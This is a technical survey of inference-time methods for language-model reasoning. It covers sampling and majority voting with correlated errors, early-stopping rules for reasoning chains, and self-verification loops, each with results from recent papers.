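Sampling more answers takes more compute even when it doesn't improve accuracy further. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) used a second model to pick the most consistent answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The last 12 samples added 0.4 points and took four times as much compute as the first three.

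### Wrong answers that every sample shares

Adaptive-Consistency stops after four identical answers, whether they are right or wrong. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such agreement is wrong. Two small models, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Gemma-3-4B, answered mathematics questions from JEEBench, which is drawn from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the questions were altered versions of the originals. With four samples per question, all four answers agreed in 10.1% of 772 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 46.2% of those.

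These percentages correspond to about 36 wrong answers in 78 unanimous cases. Unanimous answers were still more likely to be right than majority votes overall (53.8% versus 24.0%), and they made up only about 6% of the wrong majority votes. A loop that intervened whenever the samples disagreed would have caught the other 94%, but it would have had to intervene on nine in ten questions.

Unanimous answers are less reliable when the questions are harder for the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, small models gave the same answer in all four samples 74.1% of the time. The right answer was missing from the four samples in only 5.5% of all cases, so at most 7.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Treating four matching answers as safe may work on GSM8K, but it would be badly wrong on JEEBench.

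Drawing more samples from the same model seldom helps with these errors. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 samples only 43% of the time. In the other cases, no way of weighting or choosing among those samples could have fixed the error. They then drew eight more samples from the same model and replaced the original answer if enough of the new samples agreed on a different one. This rarely changed anything when five or six had to agree, and never when seven or eight did.

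Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the same effect with 28 models that approved or rejected items such as factual claims and computer programs. They estimated the correlation between two voters' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means both voters tend to fail on the same items. The median for repeated samples from one model was 1.00.

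### Changing the prompt, the method or the model

Repeated samples can share errors, and small changes to the prompt do little to correct them in strong models. When Ku shuffled the answer options, GPT-5 corrected only 2 of its 12 wrong answers and missed 3 questions it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy also stayed nearly the same whether the prompt was minimal, described an expert's method or demanded a single letter. Agreement across reordered options is also weak evidence on its own that an answer is right. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), answers that stayed the same across eight orders were right only 30.2% to 66.3% of the time.

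Changes that bring in different information or a different method work better. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) tested models that search while they reason. Their method returns to a step in the reasoning and either rewords the search query, has the model treat its earlier findings as unhelpful, or has it check the final answer. The confidence signal is the share of resulting answers that match the original. The altered runs retrieved an average of 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for other methods. The signal's AUROC was on average over 5% higher than that of the best earlier methods, and about three runs were as effective as ten ordinary samples.

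For mathematics, the model can write a program instead of reasoning in words. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) alternates between the two and can stop after one sample of each if their answers agree. Ma and Zhang also had models write eight programs per problem and replaced the original vote when at least six programs agreed on another answer. This corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. When only five programs had to agree, it corrected 2.81 and made 0.67 correct answers wrong. Running a program avoids the model's arithmetic slips, but the program can still use the wrong approach.

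Combining different models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Li and Hai found an average correlation of about 0.6 between open models from different families. If every voter has accuracy *p* and every pair has correlation ρ, their formula for the error rate of an unlimited majority vote is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*. For voters that are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of 13.9%, however many of them vote. With independent errors, the rate would fall to zero.

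The loss can also be expressed as the number of independent voters a group is worth. If *r* is the ordinary correlation between whether one voter is right and whether another is, *n* voters are worth *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek when they made trading calls on the same stocks and dates, so the three models were worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

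When different models vote, weak models can also outvote a strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Ma and Zhang's results support the same conclusion. Letting a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote fixed up to 9.04 answers per 100 cases. But when the weaker model was the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the combination was less accurate than a vote among the stronger model's eight answers alone, despite the extra computation spent on the weaker model's 16 samples.

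## Stopping a chain of reasoning early

A single chain of reasoning can be longer than it needs to be. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains because these bring more right answers on hard problems, but the models then write long chains on easy problems too. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) measured the excess in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using five sets of mathematics and science questions. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the point where the model would first have given its final answer. Not all of these tokens are wasted, because a model can reach its final answer, drop it and return to it later.

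That first point is known only in hindsight. Midway through a chain, the software can find out what the model would answer now, but not whether further reasoning would keep that answer, correct it or make it wrong. Compared with letting the chain finish, stopping causes a break if the current answer is wrong and the full chain would have ended right, and a fix if the current answer is right and the full chain would have ended wrong. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the saved tokens matter more than the net loss of correct answers, which is the number of breaks minus the number of fixes.

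Unlike in a search loop, the trigger here is usually high confidence, so a model that is confident but wrong stops before the steps that might have corrected its error.

### Asking for a trial answer

The most direct way to learn what a model would answer partway through its reasoning is to prompt it for an answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He et al., 2025) describes two methods that do this. One of them, DEER, inserts a prompt for the final answer when the model generates a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction. The model writes a short trial answer, and the software computes the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If the mean exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, the software ends the reasoning. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

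Dynasor uses agreement between answers instead of probabilities. It prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, and stops the reasoning once several answers in a row are the same.

Trial answers also use tokens, and a model that rarely becomes confident writes many of them. When Min and colleagues included these tokens in the total, DEER used more than four times as many tokens as the full chain of reasoning for one 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

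Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, avoid writing a trial answer. After each paragraph, their software adds the marker that ends the reasoning, reads the entropy *E* of the next token, and then lets the reasoning continue without the marker. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one token. The entropy tends to fall and then level off, so the software tracks its running mean *M* and variance *V*:

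*M* ← (1 − α)*M* + α*E*

*V* ← (1 − α)*V* + α(*E* − *M*)²

With α set to 0.2, these mostly reflect the last five checks. After a correction for the starting values, the software ends the reasoning when *V* falls below a threshold. This saved 12–22% of tokens on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, without lowering accuracy. But on questions a model can't solve, the entropy often doesn't settle, so the chain runs to its limit. The main GPQA-Diamond results include only questions that the model eventually solved.

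A small model can also compute this entropy from another model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues used the entropy from a local model with 4 billion parameters to decide when to stop the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interface gave no token probabilities. This works only if the interface shows the full reasoning, and they found no other commercial model whose interface did so at the time.

All these signals can be measured only after the model has done some reasoning. Tan and colleagues tested whether DEER and Dynasor could be used to decide, before the first step, whether the model should reason. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA-Diamond, DEER skipped the reasoning for only 4% of questions, so it saved almost no computation. Dynasor skipped it for 53%, and accuracy fell from 47.5% to 31.3%.

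### Following confidence over time

DEER can't stop a chain in which the model never becomes confident, and such chains can be the longest. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) examined a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME problems in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*. Chains that ended in a wrong answer averaged more than 25,000 tokens, compared with about 12,000 for those that ended in a right one. Confidence rose late in the wrong chains too, so early confidence distinguished wrong chains from right ones better than late confidence did.

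Their method, CoDE-Stop, therefore stops either when the model is confident or when its confidence has been poor for too long:

1. At check *k*, the software obtains a trial answer and the average probability *c*ₖ of its tokens.
2. It stops if *c*ₖ reaches a threshold, which starts a little above 0.9 and reaches its maximum at the second check.
3. Otherwise, it computes 2*c*ₖ − *c*ₖ₋₁, which is where confidence would be at the next check if it kept changing at the same rate. If this is below 0.55, it marks the check as unproductive.
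4. For every marked check *i* so far, it adds ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ᵢ) + 1 to a score, where *T* is the number of tokens written by that check. It stops if the score reaches a limit τ.

In this invented trace, the maximum confidence threshold is 0.97 and τ is 5. The software can't mark the first check because no check comes before it.

| Check | Tokens written | Trial answer | Confidence | Projected confidence | Score |
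|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 18 | 0.60 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.40, marked | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 24 | 0.45 | 0.40, marked | 2.41 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 24 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 31 | 0.50 | 0.30, marked | 4.43 |
| 6 | 6,000 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.30, marked | 5.97, so reasoning stops |

The score rises even at check 4, because earlier marks gain weight as the chain grows. On the same trace, a confidence threshold of 0.95 would have let the reasoning continue, and a rule requiring three identical answers would have stopped it at check 4 with the answer 24. When CoDE-Stop ends the reasoning for lack of progress, it still has the model give a final answer, although a system could decline to answer instead.

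CoDE-Stop used 25–50% fewer tokens than full chains, with accuracy close to that of the other stopping methods. Much of its second signal seems to come from chain length. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights so that they always summed to one, the score no longer grew with length and the savings almost disappeared. Adding a 40-step limit to DEER also shortened the wrong chains, though less than CoDE-Stop did at the same accuracy. The limit τ also depends on length. The researchers tuned it on 40 problems, then scaled it by the average chain length of each new set of questions, which a developer would have to estimate beforehand.

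### Training a model to recognize the stopping point

Probes on a model's internal activations can determine when to stop reasoning, without trial answers along the way. In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to read the activations whenever a model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To get training labels, they cut finished chains at these words, had the model answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was right.

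In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a small extra network to predict whether the model's final answer has already appeared in the chain. To label the training data, they used another reasoning model to find where the answer first appeared in finished chains. During use, the network makes a prediction at every token, and the reasoning ends when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

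If LYNX worked perfectly, it would stop as soon as the model had a right answer, which could also prevent the model from abandoning that answer later. A perfect version of TERMINATOR would return the same answer as the full chain, right or wrong, so it would save tokens without correcting any errors.

TERMINATOR shortened reasoning chains by 14–55% on average across mathematics, science and programming tasks. With Qwen3-8B, the average time per MATH-500 problem fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. It often stopped later on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, which wastes tokens but is safer than stopping too soon. For example, a version trained only on programming left chains on science questions at 96% of their full length.

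At one setting, LYNX raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 from 68.0% to 76.2% and cut its token use by 35.5%. Part of that gain in accuracy may come from the test's limit of 13,000 tokens per chain, since stopping early lets a model answer before it reaches the limit. At the same setting, the much stronger QwQ-32B used 22.4% fewer tokens and scored 90.8%, compared with 91.0% for full chains.

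### How often the first stop is wrong

Min and colleagues tested the two trial-answer signals on finished chains from each of five models on each of five question sets. They obtained a trial answer at every step and found where each rule would first have stopped the chain. The confidence rule required a score above 0.95, and the agreement rule required three identical answers in a row. The answer at the first stop was wrong in 44% of cases for the confidence rule and 64% for the agreement rule. On AIME problems, these figures reached 69% and 83% for the worst-performing model.

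These failure rates overstate the harm from stopping, because some of the full chains would also have ended in a wrong answer. Min and colleagues found that the remaining reasoning would have corrected 42.4% of the wrong answers under the confidence rule and 54.8% under the agreement rule. Multiplying these averages by the average failure rates gives about 19 harmful stops per 100 for the confidence rule and 35 for the agreement rule. These estimates are rough, because the two sets of averages may weight the question sets differently.

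In the strongest of the five models, further reasoning would have corrected 57.4% of wrong stops based on confidence and 66.0% of those based on agreement, the highest shares of any model tested. A more capable model may therefore lose more from each wrong stop, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

Counting only the breaks overstates the loss, because stopping early sometimes keeps a right answer that the model would later have changed. The table shows the net effect of running the methods live, giving average accuracy across the five question sets, with the share of tokens saved in brackets. Negative savings mean that a method used more tokens than the full chain. Answer Convergence stops when consecutive trial answers agree, and PUMA is Min's own method.

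| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1% (82%) | 21.9% (84%) | 23.2% (91%) |
| Dynasor | 45.9% (37%) | 58.3% (−5%) | 79.7% (3%) |
| DEER | 57.9% (22%) | 61.2% (−31%) | 81.3% (22%) |
| PUMA | 60.2% (36%) | 64.7% (20%) | 82.5% (28%) |

Answer Convergence lost 23 to 59 points by stopping at the first sign of agreement. DEER lost at most 3.1 points, far less than 19 breaks per 100 stops would suggest. Fixes may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that DEER checks confidence only at certain words, so it has fewer chances to stop too soon than the test on finished chains, which checked at every step.

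Min and colleagues tried stricter confidence thresholds, from 0.93 to 0.97, and agreement among up to eight answers, using the 7-billion-parameter model on two difficult question sets. No setting kept the rate of wrong stops low while also shortening the reasoning substantially.

PUMA also checks the reasoning itself, using a small model to compare each step with the previous one. It requests a trial answer only when a step mostly repeats what came before. It normally stops the reasoning if the first trial answer has a confidence above 0.98 and the next one is the same, with little or no drop in confidence. A fallback ends long chains that keep repeating themselves.

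Removing the repetition check lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.1 points, and removing the confidence requirement lowered it by 6.5. Confidence was therefore still useful, but it worked better when the software checked it at fewer, better-chosen moments. PUMA's apparent gain over full chains is less convincing because, for this model, it came entirely from two AIME sets of 30 problems each. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.0 points on OlympiadBench, another set of difficult problems.

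### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to set a threshold that carries a guarantee about future questions, which a threshold chosen by trial and error lacks. Suppose developers collect many points in past chains where stopping would have given a wrong answer, and set the threshold so that the model's confidence exceeds it at only 5% of them. On new questions, confidence should then exceed the threshold at about 5% of such points.

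The limit relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new cases differ from the calibration cases only by chance. The same model must be answering the same mix of questions in the same way. The limit holds even if the probe is poor, but the threshold then becomes so strict that the software rarely stops a chain early.

LYNX decides when to stop using a conformal threshold, with a confidence level *c* that the user chooses. Akgül and colleagues present the threshold as a limit on wrong stops, but their published formula calibrates it on points where stopping would have been right. About a share *c* of those points therefore pass, and the formula doesn't limit how many wrong stops pass too. Raising *c* under this formula would also make the software stop sooner, whereas in the experiments it stopped later. An example in the paper suggests that the software used a different rule, which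 stops the chain only when the calibration data make "unsafe to stop" an implausible label. Such a rule could limit wrong stops.

Even a valid limit of this kind applies to only one stopping point at a time. If a chain has 20 bad stopping points and each has an independent 5% chance of ending the reasoning, it has a 64% chance of stopping at one of them.

The guarantee also no longer applies when the questions differ from those used for calibration. Akgül and colleagues calibrated LYNX on problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn, and then used the same thresholds on other problem sets. With QwQ-32B and *c* at 0.95, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on MATH-500. On the harder AIME 2024, it fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, a difference of only two problems. With *c* at 0.70, accuracy fell by 11.2 points on MATH-500 and by 23.3 points, or seven problems, on AIME 2024.

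A transferred threshold can also be too cautious. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, tested Conformal Thinking, which sets its threshold to meet a chosen error rate. They calibrated it with one model on AIME problems and applied it to other models and question sets. For strict error rates, the 50 calibration problems were often too few to find any valid threshold. For looser rates, the threshold tended to make chains run longer than necessary.

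### Detecting a change

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat early stopping as a problem of detecting when the entropy of a model's trial answers changes. They found that this entropy is high while the model explores a problem and then drops abruptly, about a third of the way through the chain on easy problems and just past the middle on hard ones.

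From 100 example chains, they estimated how likely each entropy value is while the model is exploring, *f*₀, and after it has settled, *f*₁. At step *i*, with entropy *H*ᵢ, the software updates a score:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*H*ᵢ)/*f*₀(*H*ᵢ)])

The software stops the reasoning when the score reaches a limit *h*. An entropy value that is three times as likely after settling as before settling adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score. If the score starts at zero and *h* is 5, the score reaches the limit after five such values in a row, so a single chance dip in entropy won't end the reasoning.

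The guarantee concerns false alarms, which are stops made while the model is still exploring. If a chain never settled, the average wait for a false alarm would be at least *e*ʰ steps, or 148 steps when *h* is 5. Some false alarms can come much sooner than the average. For example, if they occurred at a constant rate with an average wait of 148 steps, 29% of chains would have one within 50 steps.

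The method assumes that entropy values differ between the two phases and that the estimates from the example chains fit new questions. If a new type of question produces low entropy from the start, the score will rise before the model has worked anything out. The standard theory also assumes that steps within each phase are independent, although each step builds on earlier ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the method tolerates moderate dependence.

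The method can detect the change correctly and still stop on a wrong answer. In the example chains, accuracy rose from below 20% before the change to above 60% after it, so some settled answers were still wrong. In tests with three models and three question sets, the method averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for full chains, and used about 10% fewer tokens. DEER averaged 59.8% and Dynasor 58.7%.

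### Betting on the signal

The e-process used by Lee and colleagues needs no calibration data. It tracks the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each step that a signal will be above its own slow-moving average. Each step multiplies the wealth by 1 + λφ, where λ is the stake and φ is the signal's distance above the average (negative if it is below). The stake can depend only on earlier steps. The reasoning stops when the wealth reaches 1/α, where the user chooses α.

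If the signal has no tendency to exceed its average, the bets have no expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. This limit covers the whole chain, so checking more often cannot raise this chance above α. With α at 0.1, the wealth must reach 10. If the stake is 0.5 and the signal stays 0.4 above its average, the wealth grows by 20% per step and passes 10 at the 13th step.

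The number of identical trial answers in a row, capped at eight and smoothed over time, worked best as the signal. Since the bets compare this signal with its own recent past, the same α can be used with other models and questions. But the guarantee covers only changes in the signal, not whether the answer is correct. If a model starts repeating one wrong answer, agreement has really increased, so the assumption behind the limit no longer holds and stopping doesn't count as a false alarm. The high failure rate of Min's agreement rule suggests that this could happen often.

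Lee and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of models and mathematics datasets, where full chains averaged 72.6% accuracy. When the method could stop only to accept an answer, it reached 56.7% accuracy with at most half the tokens and 69.0% with at most 80% of the tokens. The best version of Conformal Thinking reached 54.5% and 68.3% under the same token limits. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step for applications that need a strict limit on wrong answers, which again requires questions with known answers that resemble those the system will face.

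## Checking one's own answer

In self-verification, a model judges whether its answer is right and revises it if it decides the answer is wrong. This extra reasoning gives the model a chance to find mistakes it could miss by stopping early. The method relies on the model being better at checking answers than at finding them.

### When checking is easier than solving

Checking a solution to an equation is easier than finding one. Solving *x*³ − 2*x* − 21 = 0 takes some work, but substituting *x* = 3 confirms that it is a solution, since 27 − 6 − 21 = 0. The check is short and uses a different calculation from the one used to solve the equation. It also exposes wrong answers; for example, substituting 2 gives −17.

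Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, point out that answers to questions about images are often no easier to check than to produce. Suppose a model reports that a scan shows fluid in the left lung. To check this, it has to find the fluid and work out which side it is on all over again, this time with a plausible answer already in view. Checking a remembered fact from memory has the same weakness.

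Checking can be hard even when all the evidence is available. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, had eight commercial models judge whether claims followed from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. Some false claims had an obvious error, such as a changed number. In others, the most prominent part was correct, and the model could find the error only by combining several pieces of evidence.

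Every model caught fewer of the less obvious errors. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3% of the claims with obvious errors but only 60.6% of those with less obvious ones. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts fitted together usually did. Asking Gemini to be stricter made it reject more claims of every kind, including true ones. These claims weren't the models' own answers, so the weakness doesn't depend on a model judging its own work.

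### Critique and revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced a simple loop that uses one model throughout:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It writes specific feedback on that answer. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* one by one, the feedback might recommend the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.
3. It rewrites the answer, with all earlier versions and feedback in its prompt.
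4. The loop repeats until the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough, or for at most four rounds.

The loop worked well on tasks with many acceptable answers. The preference score for GPT-4's conversational replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Of two other models, one gained 0.2 points and the other gained nothing.

The mathematics results were poor because the models rarely noticed their mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, but it had answered only 74.8% correctly, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain from revising rose above 5%.

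Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* how much self-correction depended on outside help. In one version of their test, software compared each answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. In the other, the models had to decide whether to change their answers without being told whether they were correct.

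| Model and questions | First answer (% right) | After revision with correct answers known (% right) | After two rounds without help (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

When the software has the correct answers, it asks the model to revise only wrong ones, so no right answer is lost. On a multiple-choice test such as CommonSenseQA, each request to revise also rules out an option, which helps the model find the right answer. Without this help, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking a model to review its answer can push it toward another option. Rewording the request changed how much accuracy fell, but none of the wordings tested raised accuracy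 above that of the first answer.

Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make revision look more useful than it is. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, a model had to write a sentence using a long list of given concepts. The original feedback prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

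The models in these tests date from 2023, and more recent results are less negative. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In their method, the model reasons in separate steps and then checks its answer. If it judges the answer wrong, it identifies the first faulty step, and the software makes it resume from just before that step.

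This fixed 10.8% of the wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the right ones. If these rates applied to every question and checking took no extra compute, the formula in the first section would put the threshold at 10.8/(10.8 + 3.9), or about 73%. On average, checking would then improve answers less than 73% likely to be right and make the others worse.

After more rounds of checking, the models were worse at recognizing the right answers still in the loop. Part of this is probably a selection effect, because answers that pass the check leave the loop, so the right answers that remain are ones the model has already rejected at least once.

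Samanta and colleagues identify judging whether an answer is wrong as the main limit on self-correction. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, correction produced gains of 15–31%. The models could often find the faulty step as well, and restarting from error-free reasoning was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as restarting from reasoning that still contained an error.

### Separate verification questions

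A model that checks an answer with the draft in view may simply repeat the draft's mistakes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by hiding the draft during the check:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers these questions without seeing the draft.
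4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where each was born, it answered Chicago and Boston, and it left both out of the final list. Checking facts this way works because models tend to answer a short, direct question more accurately than they state the same fact in a long answer.

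The researchers tested the method with Llama 65B on 56 questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city. The first drafts averaged 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. After the model answered verification questions with the draft hidden, its final lists averaged 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong ones. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%, but their number fell by about a third. When the model could see its draft while answering the verification questions, the share reached only 29%.

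On questions with several short answers, the method removed wrong answers and also added right ones, and F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.48. But if the model has learned a false birthplace, it may give the same wrong answer when asked directly. For this reason, *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends combining the method with a search for outside information, especially in specialized fields such as engineering.

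### Rechecks inside a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often check their work without a separate prompt. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label the steps in mathematical reasoning by four open models. They distinguished rethinking, in which a model changes its approach, from rechecking, in which it verifies an earlier result. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The labels don't show whether that result was right, so the models may have confirmed some mistakes.

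The few rechecks that correct an error still matter. To measure their value, Long and colleagues used a small classifier to detect the start of each recheck, then automatically inserted a sentence stating that no further checking was needed. The model usually moved on.

They also tried suppressing only the rechecks that seemed unlikely to help. The software looked up the 30 most similar cases in a collection of 10,000 earlier rechecks and stopped the new recheck if more than 80% of those 30 had changed nothing. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with the reduction in tokens in brackets.

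| Model | No suppression | All detected rechecks suppressed | Selected rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% (11%) | 81.4% (9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% (11%) | 65.8% (8%) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% (13%) | 83.5% (9%) |

Suppressing every detected recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. This may understate the value of rechecking, because some models started checking again despite the inserted sentence. Suppressing only selected rechecks kept most of the savings with little change in accuracy. Some of the problem sets are small, so differences of half a point are weak evidence of an improvement.

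The selective version uses the record of similar checks instead of the model's current confidence. In effect, it estimates the fix rate, which the formula in the first section requires and a confidence score doesn't provide. That rate also depends on the problems. About 30% of the earlier rechecks, which came from older contest problems, corrected something, compared with 5–15% in the main analysis.

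Continuing to check an answer after reaching it also has a modest effect. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. Models did more of this checking on easier problems, where it was less likely to be needed.

### When a verdict should overturn a vote

A model can also check several sampled answers and choose among them. The votes for an answer are already evidence that it is right, so the checker's verdict must be strong enough evidence to outweigh them. Agrawal and colleagues, whose results on unanimous errors are in the section on sampling, calculated how strong it must be.

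Their rule uses odds. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The strength of an approval is its likelihood ratio:

Λ = share of right answers the checker approves / share of wrong answers it approves

By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies an answer's odds by Λ. A less common answer should therefore replace the majority answer only if

Λ > odds of the majority answer / odds of the less common answer.

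On the GSM8K development set, answers with three of four votes were right 77.8% of the time (odds of about 3.5), and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11). Overturning a 3–1 vote therefore required a likelihood ratio above 32.4. When the votes split 2–1–1, choosing a one-vote answer required a ratio above 9.7. In a 2–2 tie, any ratio above 1 was enough.

Agrawal and colleagues then measured two checkers: the model that had produced the answers (the solver) and gpt-oss-120b, a larger model trained to reason.

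| Checker on GSM8K | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an approved one-vote answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 57.0% | 36.5% | 1.6 | about 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 1.8% | 47.5 | about 84% |

The last column multiplies the odds that a one-vote answer is right by each likelihood ratio. The majority answer has a 77.8% chance of being right. A one-vote answer is still far less likely to be right than that if the solver approves it, but slightly more likely if the stronger checker does. The rule updates each answer separately, so these percentages don't have to add up to 100%.

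Substituting a proposed root into an equation shows whether the root is correct, provided the arithmetic is right. Because a wrong root then never passes, the likelihood ratio for a pass is infinite, and a single successful check can outweigh any number of votes.

The main experiment tested whether these ratios predicted the effect of checking. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics question four times. If all four answers agreed, the software accepted that answer, so unanimous errors went unchecked. Otherwise, a checker examined one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts. It had to quote the facts each solution used, compare them with the question, and then judge each solution sound or flawed.

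The software chose the sound answer with the most votes, or kept the majority answer if none was sound. The first two rows of the table use the same prompt, answers and rule, with only the checker changed. In the third row, the stronger checker could reason freely and name its choice without filling in the required form. All changes are relative to an ordinary majority vote.

| Checker | GSM8K: fixes / breaks, change in points | MATH-500: fixes / breaks, change in points | JEEBench: fixes / breaks, change in points |
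|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | 18 / 57, −3.3 | 28 / 50, −2.3 | 33 / 50, −2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 / 2, +5.0 | 59 / 1, +5.9 | 28 / 1, +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, free-form | 67 / 1, +5.6 | 99 / 5, +9.6 | 98 / 0, +12.7 |

On every set of questions, the solver changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, although the loss on JEEBench could be due to chance. The stronger checker changed almost none from right to wrong.

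The solver often discussed the right evidence but misapplied it. In one problem, Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. The solver quoted this condition word for word, then approved a calculation that counted every mowing. In 83% of 41 similar checks from the development data, it discussed the crucial condition but still approved the solution that misused it.

The detailed form didn't improve the stronger checker's choices. As the questions got harder, the share of right answers that the checker marked as sound on the form fell from 86.7% on GSM8K to 25.0% on JEEBench. The software then kept many wrong majority answers that the same checker could correct when it reasoned freely. The form also used more tokens. Agrawal and colleagues could not establish why the form led the checker to approve so few right answers.

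Most of the successful changes came from votes closer than 3–1. On GSM8K, these closer votes accounted for 52 of the 66 changes made with the form, and their required ratio was between 0.2 and 6.3. For 3–1 votes, the required ratio rose to 51.9 when the researchers recalculated it on the full dataset, just above the checker's 47.5. The 14 changes to 3–1 votes still fixed 10 answers and broke 2, so the threshold is only approximate.

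The researchers note several limits of the experiment:

- The stronger checker, gpt-oss-120b, had helped select the altered half of the questions by solving them correctly. On the unaltered questions, its gains with the form were smaller but still clear on two of the three sets, at 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.
- The stronger checker came from a different model family, was much larger and had been trained to reason, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.
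- The team did not compare checking with four extra samples from the solver.
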